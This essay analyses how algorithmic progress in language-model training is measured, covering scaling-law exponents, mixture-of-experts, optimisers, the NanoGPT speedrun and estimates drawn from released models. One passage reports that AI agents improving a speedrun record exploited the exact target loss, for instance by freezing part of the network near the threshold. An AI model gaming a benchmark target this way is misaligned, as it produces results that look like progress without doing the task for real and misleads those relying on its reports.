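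The 2023 estimate is sensitive to the exponents because it extends both lines about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest runs, which used roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25%, or about 0.006, in each direction. If the altered line still passes through the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860. If they keep the coefficient fixed, it ranges from 17 to 2.16 million.

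The second range is so wide because the coefficient is the reducible loss at a budget of 1 FLOP. Holding it fixed makes the line pivot at that budget, far below any real run, so the altered line misses the losses that Gundlach and colleagues measured. The first range comes from a fairer test. Over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, it corresponds to progress of 1.75-fold to 2.6-fold a year. In both tests, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain. Varying the assumed irreducible loss from 1.6 to 2.2 has little effect on the exponents.

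A 25% error is much larger than the statistical uncertainty of the fits, which is at most 0.001 for each exponent. But that uncertainty covers only the scatter of the points around the line, not the more serious risks of poor tuning or a bend in the curves at larger scales.

### The case that architecture rarely matters to the slope

Before these experiments, most researchers thought the data determined the exponent and that architecture had little effect on it. Gundlach and colleagues cite several theoretical papers and two experimental ones that support this view. Hestness and colleagues (2017) found no difference in exponent between LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, a related design, or between the optimisers Adam and SGD. Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference among several Transformer designs, including hybrids with LSTM parts.

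These results conflict less with the LSTM experiments than they seem to, because neither study compared a pure LSTM with a pure Transformer, and both measured how loss falls with more data, not with more compute. In a scaling law with separate terms for model size N and data D, such as A/N^a + B/D^b, the compute exponent is ab/(a + b) when compute is split optimally between the two. An architecture that makes better use of extra parameters would raise a, and therefore the compute exponent, even if the data exponent b stayed the same.

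Ho and colleagues found negligible change in the exponents in their data on released models. When they allowed the exponents to drift over time, the estimated rates were only about 0.001 to 0.01. A version of their model that attributed all progress to changing exponents predicted new data about as well as a version with no progress. However, a steady drift poorly describes a single jump when developers switched to Transformers. The data also come from models that developers chose to train, and few would have spent a frontier budget on an LSTM after 2017.

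The closest independent support comes from speech recognition. Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained LSTMs and Transformers as acoustic models, which process recorded sound, and found a steeper exponent for the Transformer. Sanderson and colleagues cite the same study as finding that LSTMs are more efficient at small scale. This matches Gundlach and colleagues' fits for text, which imply that the two architectures' scaling lines cross. The speech and text results therefore agree, but both experiments were far below frontier scale.

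### Mixture-of-experts designs

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers of a Transformer with parallel sub-networks called experts. Each token uses only a few experts, so the model can have far more parameters without using more compute per token. Gundlach and colleagues took their constant gain of 2 from earlier studies rather than training such models themselves. One of those studies found a gain slightly below 2 for vision models. Another reported a gain of 3 but did not compare models at equal compute.

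Studies of newer designs report larger gains that grow with scale. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) ran more than 100 experiments with models of 129 million to 3.7 billion parameters. They varied granularity, or how finely they divided the experts, and fitted separate scaling laws to mixture-of-experts and dense models. According to these laws, a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and the advantage exceeds 40-fold above 10^25 FLOP.

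Their fitted exponents suggest that little of this growth comes from a steeper slope at fixed granularity. Loss falls faster with data in mixture-of-experts models than in dense ones (exponents of 0.147 and 0.127), but more slowly with parameters (0.115 and 0.126). The formula above then gives a compute exponent of about 0.065, barely more than the dense model's 0.063. The best granularity also rises with budget, from 8 near 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 64 near 6 × 10^24, so part of the growing gain comes from increasing granularity as the model grows.

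Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models and searched for the best learning rate and batch size at different budgets. They fitted a formula for efficiency leverage, their term for the gain over dense models. The formula predicts a gain of just over 7 at 10^22 FLOP for a model that activates 3.1% of its experts. It also implies that each tenfold increase in compute raises this gain by about 26%.

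A test of the prediction compared a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters to a dense model with 6.1 billion, both trained on the same trillion tokens. Their final losses differed by about 0.01, and the mixture-of-experts model scored slightly higher on average across benchmarks (45.5 against 44.0). This supports a gain of about 7 at one budget, but one pair of models cannot confirm that the gain grows with compute.

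| Change | Gain at 10^22 FLOP | Growth in the gain when compute rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to historical Transformer (Gundlach and colleagues) | About 1,300 | 2.1-fold |
| Dense to mixture-of-experts (Krajewski and colleagues) | About 26, interpolated | 1.15-fold |
| Dense to mixture-of-experts (Tian and colleagues) | 7 | 1.26-fold |
| Dense to mixture-of-experts (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2 | None, by assumption |

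Tian and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to the sparser models used by Krajewski and colleagues, which activated one expert in 64 instead of one in 32. They also note that the earlier comparison used the same training settings at every budget, which can disadvantage one of the two designs. Tian and colleagues tuned their models more carefully and found a smaller gain, as often happens in such comparisons, but the gain still grew with compute.

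Clark and colleagues (2022) had concluded the opposite, that dense models overtake mixture-of-experts models at large sizes. Both newer papers attribute this result to the study's fixed dataset of 130 billion tokens. Mixture-of-experts models need more training to perform at their best, so a fixed dataset leaves the largest ones undertrained. Theory does not settle whether adding experts changes the exponent. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) sets out when it mainly changes the constants in a scaling law and leaves the exponents alone.

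In the current version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues accept that newer recipes may be scale-dependent but place them outside the period they study. Their constant gain of 2 is therefore defensible for a history that ends in 2023, but forecasters should not apply it to later years. Replacing it with a gain of 7 would raise their total from 3,360 to about 12,000. However, gains in FLOP overstate the savings in money, because the developer has to store all the experts and move data between them. Tian and colleagues' test model had 17.5 billion parameters in total, nearly three times as many as the dense model they compared it with.

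### Optimisers

Optimisers are easier to compare, because researchers can change the optimiser and keep everything else the same. AdamW, the standard one, scales the adjustment to each parameter separately, while newer ones such as Muon and SOAP work on whole matrices of parameters. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) and several other recent papers examine whether the newer optimisers improve the exponent or only the constant.

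Most measurements on language models suggest that innovations change the constant in the scaling law rather than the exponent. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) fitted nearly identical exponents of about 0.05 for AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon. At one target loss, AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon and 2.01 times as much as the modified version. But *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) notes that a fit to total compute merges model size and data into one variable, so it cannot represent a speedup that shrinks as models grow.

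Some evidence of such shrinkage comes from *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), which compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The matrix-based optimisers' speedup over AdamW fell from 1.4-fold for the smallest models to 1.1-fold for the largest. The paper also attributes many reported twofold gains to a badly tuned baseline, since changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could double its speed.

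*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports a steady advantage of about 1.4-fold from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but only with particular rules for changing the learning rate and weight decay as the model grows. With a less suitable rule, the advantage fell below 1.1-fold at the largest size. Wen and colleagues tuned their smaller models thoroughly but extrapolated the settings for their 1.2-billion-parameter models, so some of the decline they saw may come from tuning. Neither study shows a gain that grows with scale like the Transformer's; the gains are modest and stay level or shrink.

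A few results suggest that an optimiser can change the exponent. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) trained five small Transformers and found a compute exponent of 0.021 with AdamW and 0.005 with SGD. Gundlach and colleagues found little difference between the same two optimisers when they gave SGD high momentum and small batches. They also found it nearly impossible to scale SGD with batches above 128, so a difference in exponent between these optimisers may depend on how well the experimenter tunes SGD.

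*Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) tested longer training instead of larger models. Muon and SOAP needed roughly 1.3 to 1.7 times fewer tokens than AdamW over most of the range. Another optimiser, ADANA, started behind both but had a steeper fitted exponent for data and caught up with Muon as training lengthened. ADANA is the clearest candidate here for an exponent-changing optimiser, although its steeper exponent applies only to additional data.

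*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) found much larger differences in a simplified model. The network's internal features are fixed at random and only the last layer learns, so training amounts to a linear regression. Loss fell as model size grew, with an exponent of 0.31 for the stand-in for Muon, 0.16 for the stand-in for AdamW and 0.12 for plain gradient descent. Plain gradient descent would eventually reach essentially the same solution as the best method, but the experiment stopped it after 2,000 steps. The higher exponent may therefore depend on that limit, and Ramani and Jain leave open whether it carries over to large language models.

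### Reinforcement learning

Much of the recent progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. A model attempts many problems, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Forethought thinks the gain from this training probably grows with scale, since a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from, and small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones.

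But nobody has measured a clean relationship between compute and gain for reinforcement learning, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the Transformer. Forethought gives two reasons why this would be difficult. Reinforcement learning follows several other stages of training, each of which affects the result. It also probably helps most by improving performance on tasks unlike those in training, which researchers have no agreed way to measure. We can therefore learn little about a large part of current progress from exponents fitted to text prediction.

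### Sorting innovations by their dependence on compute

Sanderson and colleagues tried to classify seven major innovations without fitting full scaling curves. They call an innovation compute-independent if it brings similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps little or even hurts at low compute but helps a lot at high compute. They estimated each innovation's gain from published results, then tested five of the seven in models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

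| Innovation | Classification | Gain estimated from publications | Measured gain, smaller model | Measured gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture-of-experts | Dependent | 7–11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
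| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a newsletter essay about this work, puts the compute-dependent share of all gains at "perhaps ~99%". The experiments cannot support that figure because they leave out the two innovations with the largest estimated gains. The upper estimate of 11 for mixture-of-experts comes from comparing the processor hours for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, which differ in much more than their use of experts. Josephson acknowledges that the classification relied on the experiments and a reading of the literature, not on tests at many scales.

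The tests that Sanderson and colleagues ran are also hard to interpret. The two compute-dependent innovations improved with model size, but their measured gain never exceeded 1. Yet both reached a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model, which by the paper's definition should have produced a gain of at least 1. Multi-query attention is a poor test in any case, because it is meant to save memory when people use the model, not compute in training. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent innovations fell from 3.5 to 1.8 in the larger model. Two model sizes, one about twice the other, are too few to distinguish a trend from noise.

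The classification also combines two separate questions, whether a gain grows with compute and whether researchers need a lot of compute to discover it. The Transformer's gain grows with compute, but Sanderson and colleagues themselves calculate that the base model in the original 2017 paper took only 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train, and it already outperformed its rivals at that size. Josephson reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and replies that the experiments leading laboratories now call small are very large by past standards.

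Gundlach and colleagues' results support Davidson's view on this point. The difference in slope between the LSTM and the Transformer was visible in runs that used about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of notable 2023 models. A laboratory that tests a new method at several small sizes has a good chance of spotting a large change in exponent, provided it tunes the old and new methods equally well. Predicting the size of the gain at the frontier is much harder, as the range from 485 to 35,860 shows.

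## Measuring the gain at a fixed training budget

To compare the Transformer with the LSTM at the compute frontier, Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate the LSTM's scaling curve about five orders of magnitude beyond their largest runs. An analyst can avoid most of that extrapolation by comparing this year's methods with last year's at last year's training budget. A forecaster also needs this comparison if compute stops growing, because developers could then use new methods only at the old scale.

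### Compute saved and performance gained

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of more efficient training. The access effect is that a given performance takes less compute, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys higher performance. On a graph of performance against spending, the access effect moves the curve left and the performance effect moves it up. A forecaster needs the access effect to predict when smaller developers will match today's best models, but the performance effect matters more for predicting what the largest developers will do next.

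The same improvement can look constant when measured in compute saved but shrink when measured in performance. In the scaling-law example with a constant gain of 3, the new method saves two thirds of the compute at every budget, but its advantage in loss shrinks from 0.07 at 10^23 FLOP to less than 0.05 at 10^25 because less reducible loss remains. Pilz and colleagues give the extreme case of programs that recognise handwritten digits. These programs have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so better methods can still reduce the compute they need but can hardly improve their accuracy. Analysts therefore usually convert a performance gain back into compute.

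### Davidson's two calculations

Davidson uses invented numbers to show how the choice of budget affects this conversion. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP. In 2026, it trains a successor with better methods and 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

In the usual calculation, the company uses the 2025 scaling curve to find how much compute the old methods would need to match the full-size 2026 model. If they would need 10^26 FLOP, the gain is 10^26 divided by the 2026 budget of 3 × 10^25, or about 3. But part of this gain may depend on the new methods having a larger budget. To remove that part, the company trains another model with the 2026 methods on the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP. The old methods might need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this weaker model, which gives a gain of 2.5.

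| | Usual calculation | Corrected calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the 2026 methods | 3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Compute the 2025 methods need to match them | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Gain | 3.3 | 2.5 |

Both results are new-budget gains, but at different budgets. If the gain follows a power law between them, it grows 1.8-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. That is nearly as steep as the 2.1-fold growth measured for the move from LSTMs to Transformers, so Davidson's example assumes a year of progress whose gain depends unusually strongly on scale. The corrected calculation extrapolates the 2025 curve by a factor of 2.5 instead of 10, but it requires an extra training run with a third of the flagship's compute.

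Davidson expects the bias to be small in practice because he guesses that companies update their reference every few months, which leaves compute little time to grow between measurements. If we assume that scale-dependent methods arrive steadily, we can estimate from his numbers that a yearly comparison overstates the gain by a third. A quarterly comparison covers a quarter of the new methods and a quarter of the compute growth, which reduces the overstatement to about 7% a year. Over five years, yearly comparisons would overstate the total gain by a factor of 4.2, and quarterly ones by a factor of 1.4.

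Davidson bases his guess about company practice on how he thinks companies arrive at the rumoured tenfold yearly efficiency gains, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle it. His conclusion that scale dependence hardly weakens the case for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI software without more hardware, depends on this guess.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

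Outsiders cannot retrain frontier models, but the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024, offers something close to a natural experiment at small scale. Contestants train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text as fast as possible on eight NVIDIA H100 chips. The model may use about 124 million parameters per token, as many as the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Each record comes with its code and training log. Because the target stays fixed while the training budget shrinks, the contest measures the access effect, at roughly 10^18 FLOP.

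METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026. The records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) puts the rate of progress at 1.61-fold a year. It spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 because it treats the contest's starting point as roughly equivalent to the methods of 2019. Measured over the 22 months in which the records were set, the rate would be about 6.5-fold a year.

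METR's classification of the records supports the longer period. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries accounted for a 6.7-fold speedup, adaptations of existing work for 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the contest for only 1.6-fold. The early contestants mostly applied years of published research in a few months.

For 2019 to 2023, the years that both estimates cover, the speedrun rate of 1.61-fold a year gives a total gain of 6.77, while the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give 2.85. The two annual rates are close only when the experiments are averaged over 2012 to 2023, for which they imply 1.58-fold a year at 10^18 FLOP. Gundlach suggests that some speedrun methods work only in the contest, and that the experiments probably missed some real innovations.

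### Fewer operations or faster hardware use

A contestant can save time by reducing the number of operations or by making the chips perform them faster. Compute equivalent gain counts only the first. Gundlach used AI coding tools to estimate the FLOP behind each record and found that FLOP fell almost in proportion to training time. Everything else, such as lower-precision arithmetic and better software, made training only about 1.1 times faster from 2024 to 2026.

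That figure looks low compared with the contest's early history in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025). Sharing the optimiser's work among the chips cut the time from 15.2 to 13.1 minutes, and a newer version of PyTorch, the software library used for training, cut it to 12.0. These two changes alone sped up training 1.27-fold. The total could still be 1.1 if other innovations made the chips run less efficiently, but the FLOP estimates may also be wrong.

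Gundlach notes that the starting program was already well optimised, so non-FLOP savings may have been larger before 2024. METR reports that Parker Whitfill estimated a 707-fold speedup on fixed hardware since GPT-2 when such savings are included. But Whitfill's and Gundlach's rates for FLOP alone are similar, at 1.6-fold to 1.7-fold a year.

Savings from using hardware more efficiently are limited, because no program can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity or store a number in less than one bit (Byrnes 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*). Byrnes also warns against counting these savings twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips, and utilisation drops to 40% because the larger system is harder to coordinate. If its engineers restore 60%, the company may record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. A forecaster who already assumes constant utilisation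 when projecting compute would then count the same improvement twice, once as compute and once as algorithmic progress.

### Records that fit only the contest

Many speedrun gains would not help train other models. One contestant gained 0.4% by excluding impossible tokens during the final test. Others tuned settings only for this model size. Gundlach reports that the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, does not expect some of the innovations to scale. But developers later used Muon, which first appeared in the third record, to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

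The most dramatic case came in October 2026, when Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, cut the record from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds. Brunborg used idle processors to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of training text. The program gives the model the most common continuations as hints, and the model learns how much weight to give them. On test passages that include lines from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice*, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, while the record-holding program has a loss of 0.03 to 0.19. Brunborg attributes most of the overall gain to more ordinary text, such as stock phrases and advertisements.

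Looking up rare phrases is a legitimate way to predict them, but a large model trained on far more text memorises many of them anyway, so the sixfold gain would probably shrink at scale. Including this gain raises the contest's total speedup to about 400-fold and the annual rate over the same seven years from 1.6 to 2.4. Time is also a poor proxy for training compute in a 6.7-second run, because data loading and other fixed overheads take up more of the run. Gundlach had already recommended measuring FLOP and data use instead as times got shorter.

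By April 2026, METR had found four records that credited an AI agent alongside a human, all for fairly minor changes. *Aster* (2026) describes one of these agents, which rewrote low-level code to reduce the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, or 1.6%. In the contest's log, the change appears to reduce the time by only 0.5%, from 92.1 to 91.7 seconds, because other contestants had improved the program in the meantime.

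In July, METR (2026) published tests in which agents could spend up to $10,000 each on improving an 85.6-second record. The best two, running on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, improved it by about 1.5% and 1%. Some of their changes exploited the exact target loss of 3.28, for example by freezing part of the network once the loss was within 0.001 of it. The contest's maintainer thought changes accounting for 50% to 60% of the speedup were good enough to accept, but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

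Agents have done better on a separate track that counts training steps instead of seconds and allows changes only to the optimiser and a few related settings. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents cut the human record from 2,990 steps to 2,930 after about 10,000 training runs. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* later compared 18 models, and the best, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps. By then the human record was about 2,600, judging by the site's scores. Automated search on this scale makes the contest a less reliable measure of general progress, because 10,000 attempts at one target will turn up many settings that suit only that target.

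### Dividing up a 600-fold fall in cost

Total training cost shows even more clearly that a single gain can combine many causes. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's estimate that OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train the largest GPT-2 in 2019. Nanochat, Karpathy's small open-source training program, now takes about three hours and $73 to train a model that scores higher on a set of 22 tests. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

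In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Byrnes offers a rough guess at the split. Gundlach makes a similar calculation for an earlier replication, which cost $672 in 2024.

| Source of the saving | Byrnes, 2019 to 2026 | Gundlach, 2019 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 10 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | Not estimated |
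| System optimisation | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Better data | 8 | 3, including less repetition of the same text |
| Total | 600 | About 70 |

The split is very uncertain because Gundlach calculates the system optimisation factor by dividing the total by the other two factors, so any error in those carries over to it. For hardware, he uses an H100 speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second, but NVIDIA's rating for ordinary 16-bit training is about half that. With the lower speed, the hardware factor is about 5.5, close to Byrnes's figure, and the system optimisation factor rises to about 4. OpenAI also never reported how many times GPT-2 passed through its training text. Gundlach assumes 10, but if it was 20, almost nothing remains for system optimisation.

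The two replications give a partial check on Byrnes's guess. The cost fell ninefold from the first to the second, although both used the same kind of training text and chips of the same generation. Most of that fall must therefore come from learning algorithms and system optimisation, which Byrnes guesses account for a 12.5-fold fall over the whole seven years. Either these contributed little before 2024, or Byrnes attributes too much to data. However, the replications aimed at different tests, so part of the fall may be due to an easier target.

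The nanochat result also counts in the speedrun's favour. Karpathy took many of the latest improvements from the contest, and they helped nanochat match a version of GPT-2 with 12 times as many parameters as the speedrun's model.

### What a small budget misses

The greatest weakness of a small fixed budget is that it undervalues methods that help only at scale. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues' rule for splitting compute reduces the compute needed 7-fold relative to Kaplan's at 10^23 FLOP, but only about 1.1-fold at 10^18. If a speedrun had been held in 2021, its participants could have discovered the new rule and recorded it as a minor adjustment. Byrnes suggests that researchers found the rule so late because it made little difference until training runs became very large.

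The contest also filters out such methods, because an entry has to win at 124 million parameters to become a record. Gundlach finds no speedrun innovation whose gain clearly depends strongly on scale. The gains look similar for models of 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and if anything are slightly larger for the smaller models. We would expect this filter to produce that result even if some rejected idea would have worked far better in a frontier run.

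A company can reduce this problem by fixing the budget at last year's frontier, as Davidson proposes, but it will still undervalue a method that needs ten times more compute to be useful. The resulting estimate is right for a forecast in which budgets stay fixed, but too pessimistic for one in which they keep growing.

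## Estimates drawn from released models

Most estimates of algorithmic progress come from models that developers have already released. The analyst records each model's release date, training compute and score, and works out how much of the improvement over time the growth in compute cannot explain. This requires no new training runs and can include frontier models that no outsider could afford to retrain. But the analyst cannot control which models developers trained, or on what budget.

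### A scaling law with a calendar term

The standard estimate of this kind, by Ho and colleagues, is that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months. Forecasters still use it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, pools it with three others. Ho and colleagues collected about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023. For each, they recorded the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, the publication date Y, and the loss on one of three standard test texts, drawn from Wikipedia and from an older collection of mostly newspaper text.

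They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, in which one part of the loss shrinks with model size and another with data. They then replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow over time:

L = E + A/N_eff^a + B/D_eff^b

N_eff = N·e^(r(Y − Y0)) and D_eff = D·e^(s(Y − Y0))

Y0 is a reference year, and r and s are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. A model from a later year performs like a larger reference-year model trained on more text. Because training compute is about 6ND, compute efficiency grows at the rate r + s, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(r + s) years.

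The analyst infers r and s by estimating how fast each part of the loss falls per year when N and D stay the same, then dividing by that part's exponent. In the preferred fit, the yearly coefficient for data is 0.036, so that part of the loss falls by about 3.5% a year. The exponent b is 0.040, so doubling the data lowers the same part by 2.7%. A year of progress is worth about 1.3 doublings of the data, or s = 0.036/0.040 = 0.90. The same calculation for model size gives r = 0.004/0.068 = 0.06. Together they imply that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues report a median of 8.4 months from repeated fits to resampled data, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

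Each part of the formula involves an assumption. Ho and colleagues set the irreducible loss E to zero in their preferred version because their data were too noisy to estimate it, and found that including it made little difference. A and B differ between test texts, but the exponents a and b are the same for every model, whether LSTM or Transformer, so a new architecture cannot change the slope in this formula. The exponential terms make progress steady and identical for all developers, so two models released on the same day with the same N and D should have the same loss. D_eff grows in the same way whether developers find better text or train models that learn more from the text they have.

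The split between r and s is unreliable. Neither yearly coefficient is statistically distinguishable from zero, and in the resampled fits one tends to be high when the other is low, so their combined effect varies less than either one. The estimate also depends on the formula. Ho and colleagues tried about 90, and the ten that best predicted held-out models gave a median of 7.8 months, with a range of 1.5 to 17.6.

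The eight-month figure also covers only pre-training from 2012 to 2023, as measured by text prediction. It leaves out post-training, the source of much of the progress since. Its uncertainty has grown too. The original interval corresponds to efficiency gains of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year. Anson Ho's 2026 survey of estimates in the Epoch AI newsletter gives an interval, recalculated with updated data, of 1.5-fold to 64-fold around the original central estimate of 3-fold. Ho adds that Parker Whitfill found a bug in the original code, but that it did not change the numbers very much.

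### When better laboratories choose different budgets

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, also raises a more serious objection, to the assumption that all developers have equally good methods in a given year. Each laboratory's efficiency may instead be the yearly trend multiplied by a factor of its own, on which the analyst has no data. This factor would only add noise if it were unrelated to the size of the laboratory's training runs. But the two are probably related, because laboratories set their budgets after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments.

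If laboratories with better methods also train on more data, the analyst credits the whole fall in loss to data and estimates too high an exponent b. The estimated rate of progress, which is the yearly improvement divided by b, is then too low. If laboratories with better methods use less data, perhaps because they can lead the market without more, the estimate of b is too low and the rate too high. The estimate of the yearly improvement is also too low in the first case and too high in the second, which makes the error in the rate larger.

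An invented example, with compute in place of data, shows how large the error can be. Two laboratories each train one model a year for two years, and every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points to a model's score. Both laboratories' methods are four times as efficient in the second year as in the first. In both years, the larger laboratory's methods are twice as efficient as the smaller laboratory's in scenario A and half as efficient in scenario B.

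| Year | Laboratory | Compute (FLOP) | Score, scenario A | Score, scenario B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smaller | 10^23 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | Larger | 10^24 | 13 | 10 |
| 2 | Smaller | 10^24 | 16 | 19 |
| 2 | Larger | 10^25 | 29 | 26 |

The true gain is 4 in both scenarios, but the analyst sees only the year, the compute and the score. In scenario A, ten times the compute appears to add 13 points, and the score at 10^24 FLOP rises by 3 points from one year to the next, so the estimated gain is 10^(3/13), or about 1.7. In scenario B, ten times the compute appears to add 7 points, and the score at 10^24 FLOP rises by 9, so the estimated gain is 10^(9/7), or about 19.

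Whitfill ran a similar test with the actual dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues, adding simulated differences between laboratories. A true improvement in data efficiency of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% when laboratories with better methods tended to use more data (a correlation of 0.5), and as 93% when they tended to use less (a correlation of −0.5). The exact figures depend on how much laboratories are assumed to differ.

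Whitfill's comparison of exponents hints at the direction of the bias. In experiments that keep the method fixed, b is about 0.37, nine times the 0.04 that Ho and colleagues found. Dividing the same yearly improvement by 0.37 instead of 0.04 would cut the estimated growth in data efficiency from 146% a year to 10%.

Whitfill calls this very much a first pass, and selection probably cannot explain the whole discrepancy. Ho and colleagues attribute it to the range of their data, since most of their models fall where competing scaling laws have similar slopes. Under Whitfill's own formulas, selection alone could lower b from 0.37 to 0.04 only if a laboratory with ten times as much data as its contemporaries used methods about eight times less data-efficient than theirs. Even then, the formulas would imply that methods were getting worse, because datasets grew by much more than 12% a year.

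### Giving each developer its own term

Estimating a separate efficiency for each developer can reduce the bias. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) does this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It converts scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, to log-odds and relates these to the developer, the release period and the logarithm of training compute.

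The differences between developers are much larger than the twofold gap in the example above. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Efficiency also varied within companies. After adjusting for developer and release date, the main developers' models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

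To estimate shared progress, Mertens and colleagues compare models from the last nine months of the sample with those from its first year. Ten times the compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, and being released in the later period adds 0.692, so the compute equivalent gain is 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the rate is roughly 3.5-fold a year.

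This is close to the figure from Ho and colleagues, but the agreement is fragile. The gain had already reached 7.8 in the middle period, so the regression shows no shared progress after that. The result also varies with the sample. Applying the same formula to the other regressions gives a gain of 2.2 for the ten major developers alone, 1.7 for the smaller half of those developers' models and 51 for the larger half. A fixed term for each developer also cannot capture a company that improves faster than its rivals.

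In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) find little change over time in the benchmark scores achievable with a fixed amount of pre-training compute. They fit a curve to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute, to describe what good post-training can achieve with a given base model. On four of six benchmarks, a curve fitted to one period still described the next. On hard mathematics problems, newer models kept exceeding the earlier curve. However, most of the periods lasted only three months. Even if efficiency improved tenfold a year, the curve would shift by a factor of only 1.8 in three months, which could be hard to detect in scores.

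### A line through the cheapest models

The other common method estimates progress from released models without a formula for loss. The analyst picks a level of performance, finds each model that reached it with less compute than any model before, and fits a line to their compute over time, whose slope is the rate of progress. Ho and colleagues tried this as a check on their regression. The compute needed to match GPT-2's performance halved every 5.9 months, compared with every 6.9 months for Gopher and every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, an earlier model from NVIDIA. Because the choice of target alone changed the answer 2.5-fold, they preferred the regression.

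Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, relied mainly on released models to estimate more recent progress. His *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Scher drew a separate line for every fifth point on the index. Five of them show how much the lines vary.

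| Index score reached | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6-fold |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210-fold |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16.5-fold |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2.1-fold |

The median line gives 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the lines Scher trusts more is 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title. Taking other studies into account, Scher expected 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

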